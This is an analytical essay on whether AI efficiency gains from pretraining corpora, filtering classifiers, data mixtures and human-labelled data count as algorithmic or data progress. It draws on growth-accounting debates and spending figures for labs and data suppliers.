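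This objection is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can measure the effect of changing the training method or the problems even if each is useless without the other. It can keep the method fixed and add another thousand problems, or keep the problems and change the method. But it cannot divide credit for the whole result between the two without choosing a rule for the part that needed both.

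A harder problem is that the gains have no natural common unit. One change lowers the loss, another lets a model process a whole book, and a third improves its performance on math problems. Compute-equivalent gain puts them in a common unit, but the result depends on the test chosen.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* partly supports counting recipe gains separately from data gains. Its experiments trained seven model recipes on seven corpora, with one run for each combination, at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. An additive model with one fixed effect per recipe and one per corpus explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so most recipe gains did not depend on a particular corpus. But the compute savings from recipes and data overlap. The separate gains from 2019 to 2025 were 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes, which multiply to 44×, while the measured joint gain from changing both was 1.57×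 a year, or only about 15× over six years. An analyst who wants to split the joint gain between data and recipes has to decide how to share the overlap.

### Five tests

Researchers have no agreed procedure for deciding whether an improvement counts as an algorithm or a data input. Their arguments rely on several properties, which can be turned into five questions.

One test is whether a gain survives a change of training corpus. If a new optimiser saves compute on web text, code and legal documents, the saving comes from the optimiser, but a saving that disappears on a different corpus came from the text. Published scores are seldom enough to tell which is the case. Another reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that two model families from 2023 match the score of Gopher, from 2021, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader saw this as a large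 gain made without distillation or specially targeted data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus held about 20 times as much text from books. The scores fit either a better algorithm or a difference in data, and only training each recipe on the other's corpus would separate the two explanations.

Even the result of a swap can depend on the measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, but better at predicting held-out text from an educational corpus.

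One test for an algorithm is whether a developer can reuse the improvement on new data without further work. A better optimiser passes because it will work on text that nobody has written yet, whereas a set of corrected labels improves only the examples it belongs to. Reuse in a new model would be a poor test, because almost anything can be reused that way, including a corpus that a laboratory has kept.

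One test is whether the cost comes once or with every token or label. Developing a method takes researchers' time and experimental compute, but running it on twice as much text usually adds little cost. A person who writes example answers has to be paid for each one. This test predicts how spending must grow for the improvement to continue, so it matters more for forecasts than for measuring past gains.

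Another test is whether the improvement draws on a finite stock, which suggests a data input. Training on a page does not destroy it, but once the best pages are in the corpus, further gains have to come from somewhere else. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares corpora that were mostly selected from the same Common Crawl, and warns that developers can take such selection only so far. Methods can run into limits too, since no amount of tuning will use more than 100% of a chip, but that limits only one method, and researchers can still look for a different one.

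One test for a data input is whether it adds information that was not there before. A model cannot learn the outcome of a 1923 court case from a better optimiser if no document in its corpus mentions the case. Selecting, reordering and repeating documents can make their content easier to learn, but cannot add new content.

### Clear cases and mixed ones

Rotary position encoding, one of Ho's examples of software, is an algorithm on every test. A Transformer compares tokens by computing the dot product of two vectors, a query q for one token and a key k for another. The rotary method first turns each vector through an angle proportional to its token's position in the text. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

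(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are, whatever their absolute positions. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular corpus. The method is a few lines of code, anyone can apply it to new text, and it contains no facts about the world. Its effect is modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites gains of about 1.7× from components such as rotary embeddings and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range.

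If a developer licenses a newspaper archive that had never been online, the archive is a data input. It may help any model recipe, but the benefit disappears when the archive is removed from the corpus, and owning it does not improve other text. The archive contains a fixed number of articles, many of which report events that no web page describes, and the developer would need another licence to add a second archive.

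The archive also shows why no single test is enough. If the publisher charges one fee for everything, the developer pays once, as it would for research, so the cost test gives the right answer only if one asks what more data of the same kind would cost. If other websites had already copied most of the articles, the archive would add little new information but would still be data.

Fill-in-the-middle training is harder to classify. The developer cuts some documents into three parts and moves the middle part to the end, so that the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. Byrnes lists this as a data-related improvement, but the reader who told him about it had listed it as a training method. By these tests it is an algorithm, because it works on any document, takes almost no resources to repeat and adds no information. Its effect on the training text is still a reason to call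 it data.

Tokenizers combine algorithm and data in a different way. The standard procedure for building one finds character sequences that occur often in a sample of text and gives each its own token. Byrnes cites a comparison in which nanochat's tokenizer and GPT-2's differed by 0 to 15% in how compactly they encoded text, depending on the kind of text. He thinks the procedure has hardly changed and that the difference probably comes from better sample text. If so, the finished tokenizer is a reusable program that improved because of better data.

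| Test | Rotary encoding | Licensed archive | Fill-in-the-middle | Tokenizer built on better text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain survives a corpus swap | Yes | No | Probably | Partly, depending on the kind of text |
| Reusable on new data at no further cost | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the cost arises | Once | Again for each archive | Once | Once |
| Draws on a finite stock | No | Yes | No | Hardly |
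| Brings in new information | No | Yes, unless already copied elsewhere | No | Only how often character sequences occur |

When the tests disagree, the improvement usually has two parts. A filter, for instance, is reusable like an algorithm but can only select from text that already exists. The corpus swap is the best test for measuring a past gain because it is an experiment with a numerical result. The questions about cost and stock are more useful for judging whether the gain can continue.

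### Better inputs and a smaller residual

Economists met the same problem in the 1950s. In 1956, Moses Abramovitz called the residual in economic growth, the part not explained by growth in measured inputs, a "measure of our ignorance". A year later, Robert Solow found that about four-fifths of the historical growth in output per worker came from this residual and not from additional capital per worker. Many economists took the residual as a measure of technical change.

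Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that most of it was bad measurement of inputs. They objected that renaming the residual "technical progress" explains nothing. Their calculation, in simplified form, is

residual growth = output growth − Σ v_j × (growth of input j)

where v_j is the share of total income that goes to input j. Suppose that output grows by 5% a year, hours worked by 2% and capital by 3%, and that workers receive 70% of income. The residual is 5 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.7% a year. If the workers are also becoming better educated, so that the average hour is worth 1% more each year, labour input really grows by 3% and the residual falls to 2.0%. Output has not changed. The accountant has moved 0.7 points from "productivity" to "labour".

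AI efficiency accounting multiplies gains. If effective compute rises 12-fold while training compute rises fourfold, the residual is 3×. If swapping the corpus with the recipe held fixed shows that the new corpus is worth 2×, and the data and algorithm gains do not overlap, the residual left for algorithms is 1.5× and the total is still 12×.

The 2× has to come from a separate measurement. An analyst who defined data quality as whatever made each token more useful could credit data with the gains from every better optimiser, because better optimisers also make tokens more useful. The residual would vanish by definition. Jorgenson and Griliches accused Edward Denison, another specialist in growth accounting, of misreading their proposal in this way. They wanted to count changes in the amount of an input, such as more educated labour, and to leave out any rise in its productivity that came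 from elsewhere.

They still estimated that the residual contributed only 0.10 percentage points a year to US growth of 3.59% between 1945 and 1965. Denison, in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), compared this with his own figure of 1.37 points for 1950 to 1962. After he adjusted for different years and definitions and for newer data, a gap of 1.12 points remained. Only 0.11 points of this came from classifying a source of growth differently, and the other 1.01 came from statistical procedures.

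The biggest of these was an adjustment for how intensively businesses used their capital. Jorgenson and Griliches had evidence that the running hours of electrically driven factory machines rose by 1.6% a year. They applied the same increase to all capital and land, including houses and farmland, which took 0.58 points off the residual. Denison questioned applying it to farmland, and calculated that the machines alone would justify about 0.03 points. Both sides agreed on adjusting labour for education, and both found that it raised the quality of labour by 0.75% a year.

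Later research mostly supported a view between the two positions, in which poorly measured inputs explain part of the residual but not all of it. The exchange shows the risk of extending one measured gain to all of AI progress. A filter that saves compute in a small model on multiple-choice questions is comparable to the factory machines, and a data term for all of AI progress would need much broader evidence. Economists on both sides could also weight an hour of skilled work by its wage, but AI researchers can't weight most web text this way because it has no price.

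The dispute also produced two rules for drawing the boundary. Jorgenson and Griliches adopted Abramovitz's rule, which counts a source of growth as an input if it has a cost, meaning "the employment of scarce resources with alternative uses", and as productivity if it is free. Denison preferred to classify a source of growth by the process that governs it. He would not have credited longer machine hours to capital if they came from better management, because saving and investment did not cause them. But he thought the choice mattered little if the items appeared separately, since an informed reader "could move them at will". Similarly, an AI study that reports the gains from its data and its recipe separately lets readers apply whichever boundary they prefer.

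### Data in the national accounts

Statisticians now have to distinguish data from software. The System of National Accounts, the international standard behind GDP statistics, was revised in 2025 and now recommends treating data that an organisation produces for its own use as a capital asset. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) explains that the previous standard counted data as an asset only if a firm had bought it. Guidance from the UN Statistics Division defines data as information that is obtained by observing phenomena, is recorded in digital form, and brings an economic benefit when used in production.

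The new asset is listed separately from software and research and development (R&D), but the divisions are hard to keep in practice. According to an IMF paper, the draft standard combined data with databases, although they are different things, because producing them takes similar inputs and processes. After trials in several countries, the UN Statistics Division reported that statistical offices got weak results when they tried to separate data from software and R&D. *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity* (2024), which covers nine European countries, concludes that about half of all intangible capital, the broad class that includes software and R&D, is essentially data capital.

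An AI developer's corpus could fall under several headings. The US estimates by Samuels and colleagues exclude purchased data and data used in R&D from new data capital, since other categories cover them. A licensed archive would therefore not count, and neither would a corpus the developer built itself if training a model counts as research. The filter that cleaned the corpus would probably be software. Text written by a model fits awkwardly into a definition of data based on observing phenomena.

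National accountants already treat software and R&D as capital assets, so a method that a company paid its researchers to develop counts as an input, just as its data does, and is not left in the residual by default. In AI efficiency studies, by contrast, "algorithmic progress" usually means everything left over after compute. The residual in the national accounts is closer to Abramovitz's idea of costless improvement, such as a method that a company reads about in someone else's paper.

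Samuels and colleagues found that counting data in the US growth accounts lowered the residual only slightly, from 0.629 to 0.605 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024, although data contributed 0.153 points a year to growth. The fall in the residual accounts for 0.024 of those 0.153 points. Another 0.058 corresponds to smaller contributions from labour and other kinds of capital, and the remaining 0.071 is growth that the old accounts missed, because data that firms make for themselves now counts as output too. In some service industries the residual rose, because the newly counted output grew faster than the newly counted inputs. Effective compute has no similar change in measured output, because a better corpus does not change how a benchmark scores a model.

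The small change also reflects how the statisticians valued data. With no market price available, they added up the costs of planning, recording, digitising, organising and storing it. This method suits an archive whose price is close to its usefulness, but it would miss most of a good filter's value. FineWeb's educational filter, for example, was worth about 8× the training compute on MMLU. A cost-based account would record only the GPU-hours spent on building and running the filter, as investment in data or software. Any saving beyond that cost would go into the residual, and calling the residual "algorithmic progress" would leave unsettled whether the filter's gain came from data or an algorithm.

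## Filtering classifiers and data mixture optimisation

FineWeb's educational filter is hard to classify as an algorithm, data or compute because it has several parts. Its makers used graded example pages, a small program that could imitate the grades, and a crawl to run the program on, and they released the resulting corpus. Other filters have the same parts, and experiments that change one part at a time show where the gain comes from.

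### How developers build and test a filter

A developer first has to decide what makes a page good. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 grade pages from a single Common Crawl snapshot on a scale of 0 to 5 by adding up points for separate criteria. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

Their small scorer used an existing embedding model to convert each page x into a list of numbers, e(x). A linear regression then found the weights w and the constant b for which

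score(x) = w · e(x) + b

came closest to Llama 3's grades. They fitted it to 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Then they scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total, under the name FineWeb-Edu.

The cut-off is a separate choice from the scorer. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb, the same classifier keeps 5.4 trillion tokens with a cut-off of 2. Penedo and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 as the best compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

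The last step is to train small models that differ only in their training data. After training on 350 billion tokens, a model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU with the filtered pages and 33% with unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The largest gains came on school subjects, as one would expect from a filter that favoured pages about education, history and politics over pages about business, entertainment and travel.

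### DataComp-LM and the choice of examples

Filters are hard to compare when every team uses its own crawl and model recipe. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) held both constant in *DataComp-LM*. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl snapshots made before 2023 and standardised the training code at five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Their main measure, the CORE score, averages results on 22 tasks, with guessing scored as 0 and perfect answers as 100.

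The best filter they tried was a fastText classifier, a simple program that scores a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, which served as bad examples. The good examples were instructions with their answers, from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents.

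At 1.4 billion parameters, this filter raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was useful gave 28.6. Ranking pages by how likely other pages were to link to them gave 26.1, worse than using no quality filter.

The examples mattered even more than the type of classifier. At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the fastText filter scored 41.0 with the instructions and forum posts as good examples. The same code scored 35.7 with Wikipedia articles and 37.5 with an approximation of the sources used for GPT-3. Both scores were lower than the 38.3 of a model trained with the same settings on data without the fastText filter. Changing the cut-off to keep the top 20% instead of the top 10% had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

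These results help show whether filters can be tested with little compute. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several scales. Scores from the smallest models correlated at 0.84 with those from models with 6.9 billion parameters, and scores from models with 2.8 billion parameters correlated at 0.98. Scores also agreed closely across architectures, even between Transformers and Mamba, which has a very different design.

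A filter's gain still depended somewhat on the training settings. The fastText filter added 2.7 points to the CORE score with a low learning rate, and 4.4 points with a higher learning rate and lower weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). Li and colleagues describe the benefits of better data and better settings as independent. This is true of the ranking of corpora, but only roughly true of the size of the gain.

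### Tenfold and threefold gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a tenfold gain from one new corpus, DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues made with their filter. Their own headline comparisons show somewhat smaller gains. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. Another of their models, trained on about 280 billion tokens, beat Llama 2 7B by five points with a seventh of the compute.

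Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect. Meta's models differed in their recipes as well as their data, and the run on 2.6 trillion tokens also included specialised collections of code and mathematics.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a threefold range for most older corpora at scales of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, and a rough conversion of the published scores into compute agrees with it. With the same learning rate and 20 tokens per parameter, models trained on C4 gained 12.1 CORE points between 2.4 × 10^20 and 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 8.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 2.7-point lead over C4 of RefinedWeb, the best of the four older corpora in the comparison, is worth about 2× the compute, and DCLM-Baseline's 6.8-point lead is worth about 6×.

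One new corpus can therefore bring a tenfold gain even though its predecessors span a threefold range. The threefold range is the relevant one for a history that ends in 2023, because the new corpus, DCLM-Baseline, came out in 2024. Using the tenfold gain would credit earlier models with data that did not yet exist.

The measured difference between two corpora can depend on how a test is scored. At 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu by close to 10 points on MMLU when Li and colleagues scored only the probability the model gave to each answer's letter. When they used the probability of the whole answer, as the FineWeb-Edu team had done, the two corpora performed about equally well. An analyst could convert the first result into a large compute-equivalent gain and the second into almost none.

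### Ultra-FineWeb and the choice of crawl

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to rely less on intuition when choosing examples. They trained a nearly finished one-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the candidate examples. If the model's scores improved, they used the candidates as positive examples to train a fastText classifier. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a similar model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

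The examples that passed included graded web pages, textbooks, written instructions and model-generated educational text. Wang and colleagues used the classifier to cut FineWeb to about a trillion English tokens. The filtered data became the 2025 corpus in the experiments where six years of improvement in corpora was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute.

Models with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.3 across nine English tests when trained on unfiltered FineWeb, 44.6 on FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 on Ultra-FineWeb. Retraining the classifier on pages it had already sorted improved results once, but another round gave no further gain. Ultra-FineWeb's lead over FineWeb-Edu fell from 1.3 points to 0.5 when the training data was 60% English web text and the rest was Chinese text and code.

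Wang and colleagues also ran their classifier on documents from another crawl, the DataComp-LM pool, where it raised the average score by only 1.7 points, compared with 3.6 on FineWeb. On a test of common-sense questions, the classifier raised the score by 2.1 points on FineWeb but lowered it by 0.8 on the DataComp-LM pool.

### Choosing a data mixture

A filter selects which pages to keep, and a data mixture sets how much each source contributes. For K sources, such as web pages, code and encyclopedias, the weights h₁ to h_K are each source's share of the training tokens. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the task as finding the weights that minimise the loss on a chosen target distribution for a given model size and number of tokens. Developers solve it much as the Olmo 3 team did, by using results from small models to predict the loss for different weights, then training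 the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

Developers long set the weight of each data source by judgement or by trying a few combinations. DoReMi, from 2023, automated the choice with a small proxy model. It gave more weight to sources on which the proxy was furthest behind a reference model, and developers then trained a larger model with the resulting weights. RegMix, from 2024, trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used regression on the results to choose the weights.

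Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the weights to the scaling law itself. Their simpler version is

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_Kh_K^γ_K) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on the target text and the constants C and γ measure how much each source helps. In this "additive" law the mixture has its own term, so the best weights are the same for every model size and amount of training. In a second, "joint" law, the values of A and B also depend on the weights, which lets the best mixture change with scale.

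To test the laws on language models, they used seven sources, including Wikipedia, books, GitHub code and Common Crawl. They fitted the constants to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mixtures not used in the fitting. Errors were typically small, such as 0.3% on C4 text and 1.2% on GitHub code for the additive law. The joint law always fits the small models at least as well as the additive law, because it includes the additive law as a special case. But on the large models it was more accurate for arXiv papers and less accurate for books, C4, GitHub and Common Crawl, so these tests don't show that the best mixture changes with scale.

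The choice between the laws affects the accounting because, under the additive law, no single compute multiplier describes the gain from a better mixture. The mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale, but the compute needed to match that reduction grows. With the corrected constants for Chinchilla's scaling law, more parameters and tokens could lower the model's loss by at most about 0.16, and achieving half of that reduction would take nearly 50 times the compute. A mixture that lowered the loss by 0.02 would therefore match the effect of about 2× the compute at Chinchilla's scale and about 5× after a 50-fold increase.

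Both laws also assume that each source is unlimited. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, dropped this assumption and ran more than 2,000 training runs in which one source was scarce. The number of times a model sees the scarce source is

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is its share of the mixture, D_total is the number of training tokens and D_target is the number of distinct tokens in the scarce source. Earlier work had found that a model could repeat a whole corpus about four times with little loss of value. Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could appear 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture was fresh text.

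They modelled the falling value of repetition with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff,target = D_target × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

The fitted constant r₁ controls how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ were 10, then 20 passes over a billion tokens would be worth about 9.5 billion fresh tokens, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11 billion.

Mixture weights are hard to reuse when some of the data is scarce. With 50 million tokens of German text mixed into English, the best share for German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained for longer. Using the 9.5% share for the larger model would have repeated the German text about a hundred times.

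### The case for counting them as algorithms

A filter adds no text to a dataset, so every page in FineWeb-Edu was already in FineWeb. A developer can also run the classifier that selected those pages on next year's crawl for little more than the cost of the computation. Filters therefore clearly count as algorithms on two of the five tests for telling an algorithm from a data input, those on reuse and new information.

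A classifier does carry outside information, in this case Llama 3's assessment of what is educational, but it can pass that information on only by keeping or dropping pages. A filter that keeps a tenth of the documents conveys at most −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per document, while the average document in the DataComp-LM pool has about 1,200 tokens. Similarly, the contest rules for that pool allow entrants to use models trained on outside data to filter or paraphrase documents, but not to introduce outside text "via a backdoor" by having a model write out what it has memorised.

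Consistency is another argument for counting mixture optimisation as an algorithmic gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens as an algorithmic gain. A rule for dividing those tokens between web pages and code is the same kind of discovery, because it also divides existing resources better and researchers also find it by fitting a scaling law to small runs.

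### The case for counting them as data

Developers can train a model on a filtered corpus without having the filter. If Hugging Face had published FineWeb-Edu and deleted the classifier, other developers would have had the same gain. By the definition of data quality, a token of FineWeb-Edu is worth more on MMLU than a token of FineWeb. In an experiment that holds the recipe fixed and changes the corpus, the whole improvement is attributed to data.

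The gain also depends on the crawl and the target, as it would if it came from data. Wang and colleagues' filter helped less than half as much on the DataComp-LM pool as on FineWeb. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence when mixing data sources. Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to C4 raised the CORE score by 2.2 points at 1.4 billion parameters, but adding the same sources to DCLM-Baseline, the better of the two corpora, lowered it by 1.2 points.

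The strongest reason to count filtering as data is that the supply of text to filter is limited. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool it came from. Four passes over FineWeb-Edu provide 5.2 trillion tokens, about a third of what Llama 3 8B trained on. A stricter filter produces better text but less of it, so a developer who needs more tokens must repeat pages or accept worse ones.

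Sedova and colleagues measured this trade-off between data quality and quantity by scoring web documents with the DataComp-LM classifier and mixing different slices of the highest-scoring ones with unfiltered text. Their top 1% held 26 million tokens. Early in training, the slice between the 95th and 99th percentiles did best, but after about 5 billion tokens a broader slice starting at the 90th percentile overtook it. At 30 billion tokens, the broader slice gave a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. Unlike a better optimiser, filtering uses up a limited supply of high-scoring text.

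Mixture weights are even more closely tied to the data than a filter is. A classifier can score any page in its language, but weights for seven particular sources are useless to a developer with different sources. That developer can reuse the procedure that produced the weights, but has to repeat the small training runs.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI counts filtering as software, but also lists filtering and finding the right data mix among improvements in data. "Software" is broad enough to cover both algorithms and data, but anyone who wants a separate figure for algorithms has to decide whether to include these improvements in it.

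### Separating the method from the corpus

It is better to record two gains than to label the whole improvement as either algorithms or data. One is the gain from changing the selection method (the classifier, or the procedure for choosing weights) while the pool of text stays fixed, and the other is the gain from changing the pool while the method stays fixed. A new classifier that picks better pages from the same crawl is then an algorithmic gain, and a new crawl or licensed archive filtered by the old classifier is a data gain. The account should also give the size of the selected corpus, because the gain from a strict filter applies only until the selected pages run out.

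Wang and colleagues ran almost exactly the experiment this needs. Their average English scores, for models with 1.2 billion parameters, were:

| Pool of text | No added classifier | Educational classifier | Ultra-FineWeb classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| DataComp-LM pool | 45.6 | 46.6 | 47.3 |

Moving from unfiltered FineWeb to the DataComp-LM pool filtered with the Ultra-FineWeb classifier raises the score by 5.0 points. The classifier accounts for 3.6 of those points (73%) if it is added before the pool is changed, but only 1.7 (34%) if it is added afterwards. Averaging the two orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers, gives the classifier a 53% share. This average is a reasonable convention, but the experiment cannot show that it is the true share, because a better pool leaves the filter less to remove.

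It is also unclear where the pool begins. FineWeb counts as unfiltered in the table, but after an earlier round of filtering, Penedo and colleagues had cut it from about 36 trillion tokens to 15 trillion by removing duplicates and applying further rules. An analyst would credit all these steps to the method if starting from raw Common Crawl, but to the data if starting from FineWeb. Studies can be compared only if they start from the same point, which is easy with public corpora but impossible with the private ones that the largest developers use.

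The labelled examples don't fit well as either data or algorithms, because they are neither part of the final corpus nor code. Replacing Wikipedia articles with instructions and forum posts raised the CORE score by 5.3 points with the same classifier, pool and training setup. If the examples count as part of the method, a large share of this "algorithmic" gain came from a few hundred thousand well-chosen documents. The most informative account would list the examples separately, with their number and source.

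## Human-labelled data, training environments and data engineering labour

Li and colleagues took the good examples for their filter from existing collections. When developers can't find what they need in a collection, they pay people to write it, and they pay engineers to build the software that gathers, sorts or tests it. This labour is harder to classify than text because some of it produces data and some produces methods, and one person may do both.

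### What the workers produce

The smallest unit of this work is the preference rating. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers usually fit a second model, called a reward model, to many such choices by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so ratings can strengthen some of a model's existing habits over others but can hardly teach it new facts.

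An expert demonstration contains much more information. A lawyer might mark up a contract and explain each change, and the model then trains on the marked-up contract and explanations by predicting each token, as it would with any other text. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Other experts write problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. The model has to find its own solution, and it can try the same problem many times.

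Training environments extend this idea to work that takes many steps. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for an Epoch AI article. They define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects. One of their examples is a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has a prompt, such as a request for a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

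Labelling guidelines set out how raters should judge an answer. Penedo and colleagues' grading prompt for Llama 3 was a guideline written for a model. When a language model does the grading in a training environment, it uses a similar document called a rubric.

Engineers deliver software, such as a copy of a website or a program that extracts text from scanned pages. Barber and Denain found that building environments mostly takes engineering skill, while writing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the subject and experience with prompting models.

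### Spending on people and on compute

Millidge based his case for a separate data term partly on the size of this industry. His evidence included Surge's revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch AI writes that Scale AI, another labelling contractor, was probably about as large. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, puts Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion and writes that Meta has since absorbed most of the company.

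The most detailed figures for 2026 are for Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. Companies that build foundation models accounted for 91% of this revenue, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

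Mercor's sales also include model evaluation, so they overstate its sales of training data. They may soon become a poorer guide to laboratory spending, because Mercor is now offering other businesses the services it developed for AI laboratories, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Estimates for the whole market are rough. *Feeding the machine*, an undated article about the industry, cites investors and insiders who estimate that AI laboratories spend over $10 billion a year on data, with about five companies accounting for nearly all of it.

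Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments alone differ by more than the market's likely growth can explain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and would probably spend three to five times as much in 2026. Even if it was spending $90 million, five times that is $450 million, less than half of the larger figure. However, Wing VC's estimate covers only suppliers that focus on coding and computer use, and Anthropic may not have spent the $1 billion it discussed.

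Compute costs far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all model developers was about $560 million in the same period, or 6% of Anthropic's expense. Anthropic's expense had grown 3.8-fold in a year, much faster than Mercor's sales. Sacra, an investment research site, puts the expense for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, including the cost of serving customers.

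OpenAI's figures also suggest that acquiring data costs far less than training. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a plan to spend $32 billion on training models that year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data. If that forecast is also for 2026, acquiring data would cost 1.6% as much as training, although the $500 million may exclude the wages of OpenAI's own data staff.

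Company accounts seldom list data separately, but they can be used to set a rough upper limit on data spending. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's estimated $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered everything else, including salaries and data. At MiniMax, a Chinese developer, compute for research and training made up 45% of expenses in the first three quarters of 2025, and all costs other than compute and staff made up 27%. These limits hold only if the companies did not record purchased data as a cost of training.

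The gap is much smaller for individual tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and the environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute to train on one. The human work therefore costs 8% to 83% as much as the compute used to train on the task. The share is lower across a whole company because compute also goes into pre-training, experiments and serving users.

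None of these ratios measures how much data contributed to progress, since a filter that takes little compute, like FineWeb's, can save far more than it uses. The price of an environment doesn't show how much a model learns from it either, since exclusive rights to the same tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain.

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data suppliers, reports that one recording of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. According to the article, model developers now measure the benefit of purchased data directly with ablations, which compare training with and without it, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. An efficiency study could use the ablation results, but developers rarely publish them.

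### The unpaid authors of pre-training text

Most of the people who wrote the web pages in a pre-training corpus received nothing from the developers who used them. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write such corpora from scratch. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and applied one formula to each:

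cost = (number of words ÷ 30 words per minute ÷ 60) × $3.85

Kandpal and Raffel assumed an ordinary typing speed, which leaves almost no time for thought or research, and an hourly wage equal to the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. These assumptions give a cost of about 0.2 cents a word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. They compared the result with the cost of training each model, which covers hardware, energy and, for a few models, research staff salaries.

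The text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, and usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also found that the text cost more than 10% of the annual revenue of eight out of ten developers, and more than the entire annual revenue of three.

Kandpal and Raffel chose both numbers to keep the estimate low. Their formula prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. A lawyer paid $400 an hour earns about a hundred times the wage Kandpal and Raffel assumed.

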